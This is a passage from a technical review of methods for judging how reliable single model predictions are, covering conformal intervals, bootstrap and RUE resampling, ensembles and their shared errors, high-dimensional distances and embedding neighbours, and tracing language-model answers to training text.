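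They tested the method on three sets of compounds, covering P-gp (a protein that moves drugs out of cells), DNA damage, and enzymes that break down drugs. They scored each method on whether accuracy fell steadily as the domain grew and whether it fell in the same way in two separate test sets. Lower scores are better.

| Data | Density and reliability | Standard deviation alone | Density alone |
|---|---|---|---|
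| P-gp | 4.40 | 2.79 | 6.82 |
| DNA damage | 1.29 | 1.92 | 4.48 |
| Enzymes | 1.01 | 2.85 | 7.84 |

Density alone was worst on all three sets, which supports adding the models' errors. But the new method also enlarged its circles in finer steps, which may explain some of the gain. The standard deviation alone was best on P-gp, the smallest and noisiest set. Aniceto and colleagues designed the scoring themselves, and it does not measure how many wrong predictions each method finds.

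The agreement term for P-gp has the same weakness as all training errors. Each of the ten models was trained on a random sample, drawn with replacement, that was 80% as large as the training set, so on average more than half of the models that voted on a compound had been trained on it.

The results also depended on which features were used to measure distance. When Aniceto and colleagues used the P-gp model's own features, even the smallest circles of the density method contained 92% of the test compounds, which made the method useless for ranking them. They got better results with 20 features chosen for how well they separated the classes among close neighbours.

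### From a local error to an interval with a guarantee

CONFINE's intervals have no guaranteed rate of containing the true outcome, and they contained fewer of the true outcomes on the small chemical sets than on the peptides. Conformal prediction, by contrast, builds intervals that contain the true outcome at a guaranteed rate. Statisticians call this rate coverage, but the word here does not mean how well the training data cover a case.

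The simplest version, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, needs a set of held-out cases, called the calibration set:

1. Train the model on the other cases.
2. Calculate the size of its error on each of the $n$ calibration cases and sort these errors.
3. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, take the error $q$ at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ in the sorted list, rounded up.
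4. For a new case, report the interval from $\hat y - q$ to $\hat y + q$.

With 19 calibration cases and 90% coverage, $q$ is the 18th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same population as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions among the sorted errors, so the chance that it is no larger than $q$ is at least 18 in 20. This holds for any model, however poor, and any distribution of outcomes.

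The guarantee holds only on average over all new cases. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts how far each patient's blood pressure will fall, using intervals with 95% coverage. If 5% of the patients are under 25, the intervals could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else. Each patient would rather have local coverage, which means the intervals are right for 95% of people with the same features.

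Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee this. Suppose a feature such as debt can take any value, and no past borrower had exactly the new applicant's debt. Outcomes at that exact value could then be completely different from outcomes just beside it, and we couldn't tell from the records. A guarantee without assumptions must hold even in that case, which requires an infinitely long interval. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that, for features of this kind, the interval's expected length is infinite at almost every point.

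Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to use intervals with 99.5% coverage. These miss at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if all the misses fall in one group of 10%, that group still has 95% coverage. The intervals are very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better for all possible groups. Narrower intervals become possible if the guarantee applies only to a limited family of groups, such as patients within some distance of one another. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes a growing body of work on such relaxed guarantees.

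### Scaling intervals by local error

The basic method gives every case an interval of the same width, as *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) points out. This suits data in which all cases are equally hard to predict. Local error can adapt the widths to other data. The method divides each calibration error by $\sigma(x_i)$, an estimate of how hard the case is to predict, finds $q$ among the scaled errors, and multiplies by the new case's own value:

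$$\hat y(x) \pm q\,\sigma(x) .$$

Suppose half of all borrowers have regular incomes, and the model's errors on them are spread evenly between 0 and 4 days. The other half have irregular incomes, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 40 days. For 90% coverage, the basic method needs intervals of ±32 days, which contain every outcome in the first group but only 80% of those in the second. If $\sigma$ is the average error in each group, 2 and 20 days, the scaled errors are spread evenly between 0 and 2 in both groups, so $q$ is 1.8. The intervals are then ±3.6 and ±36 days, and each group has 90% coverage.

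In practice $\sigma$ has to be estimated from data. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review, describes training a second model to predict the first model's errors from the features. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2014) uses either the distance to the nearest neighbours or the spread of their outcomes, each divided by its median over the training set. These two quantities measure coverage and noise, so they miss regions like group 2 in the earlier example, where the outcomes agree but the model is wrong.

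The average coverage guarantee still holds when $\sigma$ is poorly chosen, because $q$ compensates, as long as the calibration cases are not used to estimate $\sigma$. But a poor choice does affect local coverage. If the neighbourhoods mix regular and irregular incomes, $\sigma$ is about 11 for everyone and the intervals go back to ±32. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) notes that scaled intervals are not generally guaranteed to achieve coverage within groups.

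### Checking coverage locally

Local coverage cannot be guaranteed, so developers have to measure it. They usually divide the test cases into clusters and check the coverage in each. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) instead train a classifier to predict from each test case's features whether the outcome fell inside its interval. No classifier can do better than predicting a 90% chance for every case if coverage is 90% everywhere, so if one does better on held-out cases, coverage must vary. The size of its advantage gives a conservative estimate of the average deviation from 90%.

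They tested this on artificial data with eight features, only one of which affected how noisy the outcomes were. With 1,500 test cases, the classifier estimated that the coverage of basic conformal intervals was off by 9.1 percentage points on average, close to the true figure of 9.8. The clusters gave an estimate of 1.6 points, barely more than the 1.4 they gave for intervals with perfect local coverage. Clusters based on all eight features mix cases with more and less noisy outcomes, much as irrelevant features make a search for neighbours less reliable.

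The classifier can also estimate the coverage for a single new case. A user could then see that 90% intervals probably contain the true value for about 75% of applicants like this one, though that estimate is not guaranteed.

When Braun and colleagues compared conformal methods on 12 real data sets, better local coverage often came with larger intervals. In the example with two groups of borrowers, however, scaling made the intervals shorter on average.

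Some models predict a distribution of possible outcomes. Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards instance-wise calibration*, check such a model using the probability it gave to values no higher than the true outcome. Among similar cases, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they pile up near both ends, the predicted distributions are too narrow. If most are near 1, the predictions are too low.

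A check that pools all cases can miss both faults because errors in different regions cancel out. Even a model that ignores the features can pass such a check. Dey and colleagues therefore train a regression model to learn how the pattern depends on the features, then use it to correct the predicted distribution for each case. On a benchmark for estimating galaxy distances from images, the corrected distributions had better local calibration than those of 11 other methods.

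The method assumes that calibration cases exist throughout the range of features. An applicant like B has one past loan nearby, so the method has almost nothing from which to learn a correction.

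## How much would the prediction change with different training data?

Even for an applicant like B, with almost no similar past loans, the lender can ask how much the prediction depends on which borrowers happened to be in the records. If another sample from the same population would have produced a very different prediction, the data are not enough to determine what the prediction should be.

Nobody can collect a second sample of the past, but the bootstrap, a standard statistical method, imitates one:

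1. Draw $n$ cases at random from the $n$ training cases, putting each one back before the next draw. Some cases appear several times and others not at all.
2. Train a new model on this resample.
3. Record its prediction for the new case.
4. Repeat many times. The standard deviation of the recorded predictions is the bootstrap spread.

Suppose we fit a straight line to four past borrowers to predict how many days late someone will pay from their debt. Two had a debt of 1 and paid 4 and 8 days late. The other two had a debt of 3 and paid 10 and 14 days late. The best-fitting line passes through the averages, 6 days at debt 1 and 12 at debt 3. A resample might contain the first borrower twice, the second not at all and the others once each. The averages are then 4 and 12, so the line is steeper. The prediction for a debt of 9 rises from 30 days to 36, while the prediction for a debt of 2 falls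 only from 9 to 8.

Of the 256 equally likely resamples, 224 contain both debts and so determine a line. The table gives the spread over all 224, along with RUE, an approximation that needs no refitting.

| Debt of new applicant | Predicted days late | Bootstrap spread | RUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 18 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 30 | 7.7 | 7.1 |

The spread grows with distance because a small change in slope shifts the prediction more at points further out. Leverage grows in the same way, but the bootstrap also uses the recorded outcomes. If the four outcomes were twice as far from the line, every spread would double.

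### Resampling without refitting

Training a large model hundreds of times is expensive. Schulam and Saria proposed resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), which estimates where the parameters would have ended up after each refit. It uses two properties of the training loss, the total penalty for errors that training minimises. The gradient of a case's loss describes how that loss changes with each parameter. The Hessian, a table of second derivatives, describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained parameters. For a resample in which case $i$ appears $w_i$ times, the new parameters are roughly

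$$\theta^{*} \approx \hat\theta - \tilde H^{-1} L\,(w - \mathbf{1}) .$$

Here $\hat\theta$ contains the trained parameters, each column of $L$ is one training case's gradient, and $w - \mathbf{1}$ lists how many more or fewer times each case appears than in the original data. $\tilde H$ is the Hessian with a constant $\lambda$ added along its diagonal to make it invertible. The RUE score is the standard deviation of the predictions over many such $\theta^{*}$.

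For the resample above, with $\lambda = 0$, RUE predicts 36 days at debt 9, the same as refitting. RUE is less accurate when a resample is lopsided. If the first borrower appears twice, the second and fourth once, and the third not at all, RUE gives 37 days and refitting gives 40.

With many training cases, the squared score is approximately

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) \approx \sum_i r_i^2\, k(x, x_i), \qquad k(x,x_i) = \big[\nabla f(x)^{T} \tilde H^{-1} \nabla f(x_i)\big]^2 .$$

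The error on training case $i$ is $r_i$, and $\nabla f$ is the gradient of a prediction with respect to the parameters. The function $k$ acts as a similarity measure derived from the model. Large errors on similar cases raise the score, as the local fit principle requires. Schulam and Saria argue that RUE also follows the density principle, because the score is high when the data barely constrain the parameters that matter for the new case. That link is looser because it uses the curvature of the loss as a proxy for density. An older method, the Laplace approximation, uses the curvature but not the errors.

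The RUE score is uninformative for a model that reproduces every training outcome, because every $r_i$ is then 0 and the score is zero for every new case, however remote. The bootstrap can fail in the same way. If both borrowers at debt 1 had paid 6 days late and both at debt 3 had paid 12, every refitted line would be identical, and the spread would be zero even at debt 900.

The memory and computation RUE needs depend on the number of parameters $d$. It stores $d^2$ numbers for the Hessian and $nd$ for the gradients, and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $d^3$ operations. For a model with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Schulam and Saria suggest ways to avoid storing the Hessian or all the gradients, but leave testing them to later work.

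They tested RUE on eight benchmark data sets, including house prices, wine quality and the resistance of yachts in water, using a network with 50 hidden units. They checked whether each method's score could separate predictions within an error tolerance from those outside it. RUE beat the Laplace approximation, a density estimate and a simpler resampling method without the Hessian on most data sets and at most tolerances. But on the power-plant data, no method's AUROC reached 56%, barely better than guessing.

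In a second test, they turned the spreads into probability distributions for the outcome. The numbers below are negative log likelihoods, so lower is better. A drop of 0.7 means that a method typically gave the true outcome about twice the probability density.

| Data | Laplace | Without Hessian | RUE | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 4.12 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.39 |
| Energy | 3.66 | 2.32 | 2.27 | 1.40 |
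| Wine | 1.47 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| Yachts | 3.88 | 2.99 | 3.02 | 1.18 |

A deep ensemble, which is a set of separately trained neural networks, did better than RUE on all eight data sets. But Schulam and Saria took the ensemble's figures from an earlier paper and trained their own network with the same settings on every data set. Some of the gap may therefore come from their network being less accurate rather than from RUE giving a worse signal.

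### Local ensembles

A prediction can be arbitrary even if resampling never changes it. Suppose that every past borrower's debt equalled their number of late payments, and that their next payment was late by three times that number of days. A linear model can fit these records perfectly with a weight of 3 on debt and 0 on late payments, or the reverse. For a new applicant with a debt of 6 and two late payments, the first version predicts 18 days and the second predicts 6. If the learning algorithm breaks ties by choosing the smallest weights, every refit gives both features a weight of 1.5 and predicts 12 days. RUE doesn't detect this ambiguity either, because the training gradients always move both weights up or down together.

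Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, proposed a score for predictions of this kind, which they call underdetermined. The method looks for parameter changes that leave the training loss almost unchanged but alter this particular prediction:

1. Find the $m$ directions in which the training loss curves most sharply as the parameters change. Let $U$ contain these directions as columns.
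2. Calculate the gradient $g(x)$ of the new case's prediction with respect to the parameters.
3. Remove the part of $g(x)$ that lies along those directions. The length of what remains is the score:

$$\mathcal{E}_m(x) = \big\| (I - UU^{T})\, g(x) \big\| .$$

In the example, the loss is curved in the direction where both weights rise together and flat in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The applicant with debt 6 and two late payments scores 2.8. An applicant with debt 4 and four late payments scores zero, because every pair of weights that fits the records predicts 12 days.

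Madras and colleagues also object that RUE and the Laplace approximation divide by the curvature, which is close to zero in flat directions. This can cause numerical problems, but they also see a nearly flat direction as a sign that the data leave something undetermined.

To check the score, they trained 20 networks from different random starts on each of four tables. The score's correlation with the actual spread of the networks' predictions was between 0.50 and 0.87. They also added redundant features to the training data, as in the example, and then changed some test cases so that these features no longer matched the rest of the data. The score identified these cases better than the distance to the nearest neighbour did.

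The results on photographs were mixed. In one test, a network learned to recognise men from pictures in which all the men and none of the women wore glasses. The task was to flag new pictures that broke this pattern. A variant of the score that uses the gradient of the loss reached an AUROC of 77.0%, against 73.8% for the softmax probability. The version described above got 36.4%, worse than guessing, but it did better than the loss variant for another label, "attractive". A user therefore cannot tell in advance which version to use. The score also depends on the choice of $m$. If $m$ is too small, the score includes directions that the data constrain, and if $m$ is too large, it misses some that the data leave unconstrained.

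### Deep ensembles

Local ensembles examine only small changes around one trained model. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several complete networks, five by default. They train each network on the full training set, but with different random starting weights and the cases in a different order.

Retraining from different random starting weights can reveal the tie that the bootstrap did not show. In the linear example, training moves both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. A model that starts with weights of 2 and 0 ends at 2.5 and 0.5 and predicts 16 days for the applicant with debt 6, while one that starts at 0 and 2 predicts 8 days.

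But a deep ensemble does not vary the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried bootstrap resamples and got worse results, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, split the variance of a prediction $\hat y$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y) = E_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat y)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(E_\gamma[\hat y]\big) .$$

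A prediction can vary with the training set, $D$, and with the random choices made in training, $\gamma$. A deep ensemble trains every network on the same data, so it estimates only the variance from $\gamma$. To measure both sources of variance, researchers simulated 20 training sets and trained ten networks on each. A deep ensemble of ten networks underestimated the total variance, as did every other method they tried, including bootstrap ensembles. They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds.

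Even the first term may not reflect a lack of data. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies simplified networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. When these networks have more parameters than training cases, the spread measures how far each prediction is from that of an infinitely wide network. The proof covers only these simplified models, but the paper cites earlier experiments in which the spread of full-sized networks' predictions also tracked the effect of using a larger network.

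### Models that are wrong together

The most serious problem is that models can agree on a wrong answer. For $M$ models with predictions $\hat y_m$ and average prediction $\bar y$,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\hat y_m - y)^2 = (\bar y - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\hat y_m - \bar y)^2 .$$

The last term is the squared spread. The term before it is the squared error that the models share, which comparing them cannot reveal. If three networks predict 20, 21 and 22 days and the borrower pays 40 days late, the average squared error is 361.7, and the spread accounts for only 0.7 of it.

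Far from the data, shared errors often come from a shared assumption. Every refit in the four-borrower example is a straight line, so if lateness levels off at 15 days, nearly all of them predict far too much at debt 9. Neural networks are more flexible, but by Hein and colleagues' argument, each ReLU network in an ensemble also continues in a straight line far enough from the data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained six networks on a wave-like function that stays between −1 and 1. Outside the training region, the average prediction was off by more than 4, while the networks' disagreement was less than a quarter of the error. On a smoother function, the disagreement was 9% of the error.

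Training for longer or adding networks to an ensemble may not remove a bias that all the networks share. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a study of networks for particle physics, every network in an ensemble had the same bias, which was strongest where training data were sparse. Ten times more training did not remove it, and neither did averaging over the networks, but an ensemble of larger networks had almost no bias.

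Mislabelled records can cause models to make the same error even where data are plentiful. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves that a majority vote is wrong only where at least half of the voters share an error, and that one-sided labelling mistakes can create such errors. Suppose a lender wrongly records 40% of defaults as repaid. In a group where 70% really default, only 42% of the records show a default, so well-trained models will all predict repayment. Resampling the same records does not correct the error.

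### Does the spread grow when the data change?

When new cases come from a different population than the training data (distribution shift), the spread usually grows, but often by too little. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 photographs and on heavily corrupted versions of them. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 57.5%, so errors became almost nine times as common, while a measure of disagreement rose almost fivefold. The average gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points, so the ensemble became badly overconfident despite the extra disagreement. For tabular data, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that disagreement accounted for most of the rise in estimated uncertainty under shift.

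The spread can even shrink in more extreme conditions. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) examined models that predict the energy of atomic structures, including graphite and diamond. As the structures moved further from the training data, the spread at first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. A threshold on the spread could therefore reject a mildly unusual case but accept a much more unusual one.

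Results for whole data sets can look much better, but they concern average performance rather than single predictions. *ODP-Bench* (2025), for example, reports rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979 between model agreement and performance on two shifted image sets.

*Wrong Together* (2026) directly measured the error shared by language models that simulate how people in different countries answer questions. Disagreement between models predicted errors in comparisons between countries with an AUROC of 87%, but the AUROC was 16 points lower for absolute answers. The models shared 58% of their error variance, and most of this shared error was the same in every country, so comparing two countries cancels most of it. Estimating each question's bias from real answers in seven countries and subtracting it reduced the average error in other countries from 0.194 to 0.129.

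## What counts as similar for images and text?

The nine loans have two features each, so it is easy to check on paper which of them are close to a new applicant. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Any signal that relies on neighbours needs a way to measure the distance between photographs, and the straight-line distance between pixel values is a poor measure.

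### Distances in 1,000 dimensions

If 1,000 training cases are scattered at random in a square with sides of length 1 and a new case is at the centre, the nearest training case will typically be about 0.016 away and the farthest about 0.69, more than 40 times as far. If each case has 1,000 random features between 0 and 1 instead of two, the nearest is about 8.7 away and the farthest about 9.5, only about 10% farther. The nearest training case is then hardly more similar to the new case than the farthest one is.

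This happens because a squared distance is a sum with one term per feature. Over 1,000 features, the large and small terms average out, so every training case has nearly the same total. With $d$ features, the average of the squared distances grows in proportion to $d$, but their spread grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

Real photographs are less extreme, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and so carry less separate information. But pixel distance also doesn't reliably reflect what a picture shows. If a cat moves a few pixels to the left, most of the values change even though the picture still shows the same cat. Photographs of a cat and a rabbit on the same lawn, however, can be close in pixel distance.

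### Almost every image is an extrapolation

The convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the training cases, also fails in high dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, restate a theorem from 1988 about cases spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new case almost certainly lies outside the hull unless the number of training cases exceeds

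$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d} .$$

For 100 features, this is about 11 trillion cases.

Balestriero and colleagues show with artificial data that this problem remains even when the data vary in only a few ways, as images might in the object, its position and the light. The number of cases needed for the hull to contain a new one depends on the dimension of the smallest *flat* space that contains all the data. If the data lie on a flat four-dimensional slice, extra features make no difference. But if they lie on a curve that bends through all the dimensions, the hull needs exponentially more cases with every added dimension, even though a single number fixes a point's place on the curve.

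They then tried embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses internally to represent its inputs. Each embedding had 512 numbers and came from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | Inside the hull, 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
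|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

An image inside the hull for all 512 numbers is also inside it for any 30 of them, so the share of images inside the hull cannot be higher for the full embedding.

Networks classify most of these test images correctly, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation in this sense is a poor indicator of how good a prediction is. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses the same definition and accepts the same consequence, that a model must extrapolate even when new cases come from the same population as the training data. This happens because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary.

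The answer also depends on the space in which one draws the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the last hidden layer of several networks to the few dimensions its activity uses. In that smaller space, most test images did lie inside the hull, and better networks needed fewer dimensions. Even so, he found that being inside the hull did not seem to be what matters.

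The same photograph can be an extrapolation in pixel space and an interpolation in a compressed embedding. Users can't interpret a warning that a prediction "is an extrapolation" unless they know which space and boundary it uses. If the boundary is the convex hull of the training images in pixel space, practically every new image would trigger the warning. A definition based on distance, such as "further from the nearest training image than 95% of held-out images are", can at least separate some images from others.

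A point in the middle of a two-dimensional plot of the training data may still be at the edge of the data, or beyond it. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to flatten the corners of an eight-dimensional cube to two dimensions. Each corner lies outside the hull of all the others, but in the resulting plots many appear to be surrounded by other corners.

### Distances between embeddings

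Most methods for images therefore measure distance between embeddings. A network trained to recognise cats should give the cat and its shifted copy nearly the same embedding. This distance measures similarity as the network represents it, which need not match what a person would call similar.

Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest-neighbours method, from 2018, was an early form. It looks for neighbours at every layer of the network, not only the last:

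1. At each layer, find the $k$ training images whose embeddings are closest to that of the new image.
2. For each possible class, count how many of these neighbours belong to a different class.
3. For a set of held-out images, count the neighbours that do not belong to the image's true class.
4. For each possible class of the new image, calculate the share of held-out images with at least as many mismatched neighbours. Predict the class with the largest share, and report that share as the prediction's credibility.

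Suppose a network has five layers and the method finds 20 neighbours at each. Of the 100 neighbours of a new image, 30 are not cats. If 150 of 1,000 held-out images had 30 or more mismatches, the credibility of "cat" is 15%. Credibility therefore falls when early layers place an image among dogs and the last layer places it among cats. Like local error, though, the method always finds $k$ neighbours, however far away they are.

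Philipsen and Moeslund (2020), in *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors*, used the distance alone. They work on automating slaughterhouses, where a robot has to position a cutting tool and mistakes are expensive. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short embedding and rebuilds the input from it, on three-dimensional scans. For new scans, the error in the rebuilt version rose with the distance from the nearest training scan. A factory could reject scans beyond a chosen distance, based on the errors it can tolerate or the number of scans its staff have time to check, and add the rejected scans to the training set.

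The evidence is limited to plots, without a correlation or a competing method, and the error concerns the rebuilt scan rather than the tool's position. Distances between embeddings have a mixed record on photographs, including the trust score's negative result on CIFAR-100.

### Different inputs with the same embedding

A short distance between embeddings is good evidence that two inputs are similar only if the network places dissimilar inputs far apart, and training does little to ensure this. The rule for the nine loans adds debt and late payments and ignores everything else, so its embedding is a single number, the sum. An applicant with no debt and nine late payments gets the value 9, as do the past borrowers at (5,4) and (4,5). The distance between their embeddings is zero, but the nearest past loan is 5.7 units away in the original features.

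Large networks can do the same thing. A classifier learns to discard details that do not help it distinguish the training classes, and one of those details may be what makes a new image unusual.

One remedy is to restrict how much the network $h$ may shrink or stretch the distance between any two inputs $x$ and $x'$:

$$a\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; b\,\|x-x'\|, \qquad a > 0 .$$

The lower limit stops the network from putting different inputs in the same place. Developers can enforce it by using layers that add a correction to their input, $x + g(x)$, and rescaling the weights so that the correction changes more slowly than the input. If $g$ changes at most $c$ times as fast as the input, with $c$ below 1, the distance between any two outputs of a layer is at least $1-c$ times the distance between the corresponding inputs.

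That guarantee is weak for deep networks. With $c = 0.9$, ten layers are guaranteed to preserve only a ten-billionth of the original distance, although they usually preserve far more. No continuous network can satisfy the lower limit for all inputs if its embedding has fewer numbers than the input, as image embeddings usually do. The limit also applies to every pixel difference between images, including those a good classifier should ignore.

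Other remedies don't restrict the network in this way. Deep k-nearest neighbours uses earlier layers, which may not yet have lost the unusual detail. An autoencoder's reconstruction error can also reveal an unusual scan. If the scan is mapped to a familiar embedding, the autoencoder reconstructs a familiar scan instead, so the error is large.

### Neighbours that several models share

Another approach compares networks that were trained separately, since they are unlikely to confuse the same inputs in the same way. In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023; conference version 2024) check whether a case keeps the same neighbours across pretrained networks, to assess whether its embedding is reliable before anyone has chosen a task for it. They call an embedding reliable if classifiers built on it perform well for that case, on average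 over many tasks.

Comparing the embeddings directly does not work. If we rotate an embedding space, every number in it changes, but a classifier trained on the rotated version makes the same predictions. Two equally good networks can therefore give one photograph entirely different numbers. Rotation leaves a list of nearest neighbours unchanged, however, so Park and colleagues compare the lists:

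1. Train several networks from different random starts, and choose a set of reference images from the training data.
2. In each network's embedding space, find the $k$ reference images nearest to the new image.
3. For each pair of networks, divide the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one.
4. Average this overlap over all pairs. The result is the neighbourhood consistency.

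If two lists of 100 images have 50 in common, their overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The method needs no labels.

A theorem explains why shared neighbours should help. Suppose one reference image lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the new image in every network's space, and the classifiers' outputs change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If their predictions for the reference image have a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$, the standard deviation for the new image is at most

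$$\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon + \sigma_r .$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma_r = 0.05$, that is 0.19. But the theorem limits only how much the classifiers disagree, not the error they share.

Park and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of two network sizes, three ways of training without labels, and two sets of photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They used 5,000 reference images with $k = 100$. To measure reliability, they built a classifier for every pair of classes and scored its probabilities against the true labels. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

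Neighbourhood consistency had a $\tau$ between 0.17 and 0.37 and beat the distance to the nearest reference image in 11 of 12 comparisons. A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that about 68% of image pairs are ranked in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The distance measure had a $\tau$ between −0.16 and 0.34. For one of the three training methods, its $\tau$ was negative in three of four comparisons, so images closer to the training data tended to be less reliable.

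Park and colleagues explain the difference with a picture of a fox, which one network places next to a dog and another next to a cat. The fox has a close neighbour in both spaces, so the distance looks reassuring, but the neighbours differ.

The advantage shrank when the networks were trained on one collection of photographs and the tasks used another. The values of $\tau$ remained positive but fell to between 0.01 and 0.16. A much simpler measure, the length of the embedding vector, did better in seven of 18 comparisons.

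Few users have ten networks, so Park and colleagues also make slightly altered copies of a single network by adding random noise to its parameters. Too little noise leaves every list of neighbours unchanged, and too much scrambles them all, so they choose the amount that makes the scores differ most across the training images. In the same 12 comparisons, this version reached a $\tau$ between 0.12 and 0.32.

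A low score can still occur either because the new image is far from all the reference images in every space or because the networks disagree about an image that is not especially remote. Showing the distance next to the consistency helps to tell these cases apart.

### Matching text

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a body of text, so its training data contain no separate records with outcomes. A training neighbour of an answer could be a document with the same words, a passage that states the same fact, or a text that produces similar activity inside the network.

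OLMoTrace, a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches for the same words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the institute's OLMo models, whose training text is public. For the largest of them, this text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tool works as follows:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training text.
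2. Keep the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. A stretch counts as distinctive if it is long and its words are rare.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how many important words they share with the question and the answer.

The search is fast because it uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. The search took 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. When another language model rated the documents for relevance from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

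These matches do not show that an answer is true. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents as supporting evidence, or as the cause of the answer. In one of their examples, the model says that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool finds web pages that say so. In another, the tool traces "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. The training text contains fiction, mistakes and false claims that the writer then refutes, and a match looks the same in each case.

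A false sentence can also consist entirely of phrases that match the training text. If a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1939 World's Fair, "the Space Needle was built for" and "the 1939 World's Fair" may each occur there many times, even though the combination is wrong.

Conversely, a true statement in new words has no match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code with renamed variables, where every new name interrupts a match. For excerpts of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a competing tool on a scale where 100 means the true source always comes first.

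Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether the amount of matching text predicts errors in the RedPajama models, whose training text is also public. They counted how often short word sequences from questions and answers occur in 1.3 trillion tokens of that text. For general-knowledge questions, the counts for the question predicted errors with an AUROC of about 60%, where guessing gives 50%. For questions about a supplied passage, they were no better than guessing. The average probability that the model gave to its own words was the best single predictor on all three sets of questions.

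Adding the counts to that probability helped a little. With a small decision tree, accuracy in spotting wrong answers rose from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set and from 71.2% to 72.8% on another. On the third, NQ-Open, it rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but this gain calls for caution. The published accuracies are consistent with test sets of only about 33 questions. Part of the gain may also come from spotting a formatting fault, because one branch of such a tree isolated 57 wrong outputs, and the published examples of these contain no answer, only the label that introduces the next question.

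Exact matching also has the same problem as the convex hull, because it treats too many inputs as new. Zhang and colleagues found that 21% of the four-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions, and 44% of the five-token sequences, never occur in the training text. One of the missing sequences is "asked king to send him". A phrase's absence from the training text is therefore a poor reason to doubt an answer.

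### How often the training text states a fact

Counting facts avoids the problem of wording, but it requires a rule for recognising a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts sentences that mention both things a fact connects, such as a person and a birthplace. Such counts are very uneven. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) shows that a few countries account for a large share of country mentions in OLMo's training text, while the others form a long tail.

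Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 language models about 14,672 facts, using at least two names for the subject of each fact. For the models with searchable training text, accuracy rose with how often the text mentions the subject under any name, and often also with how often it uses the particular name in the question.

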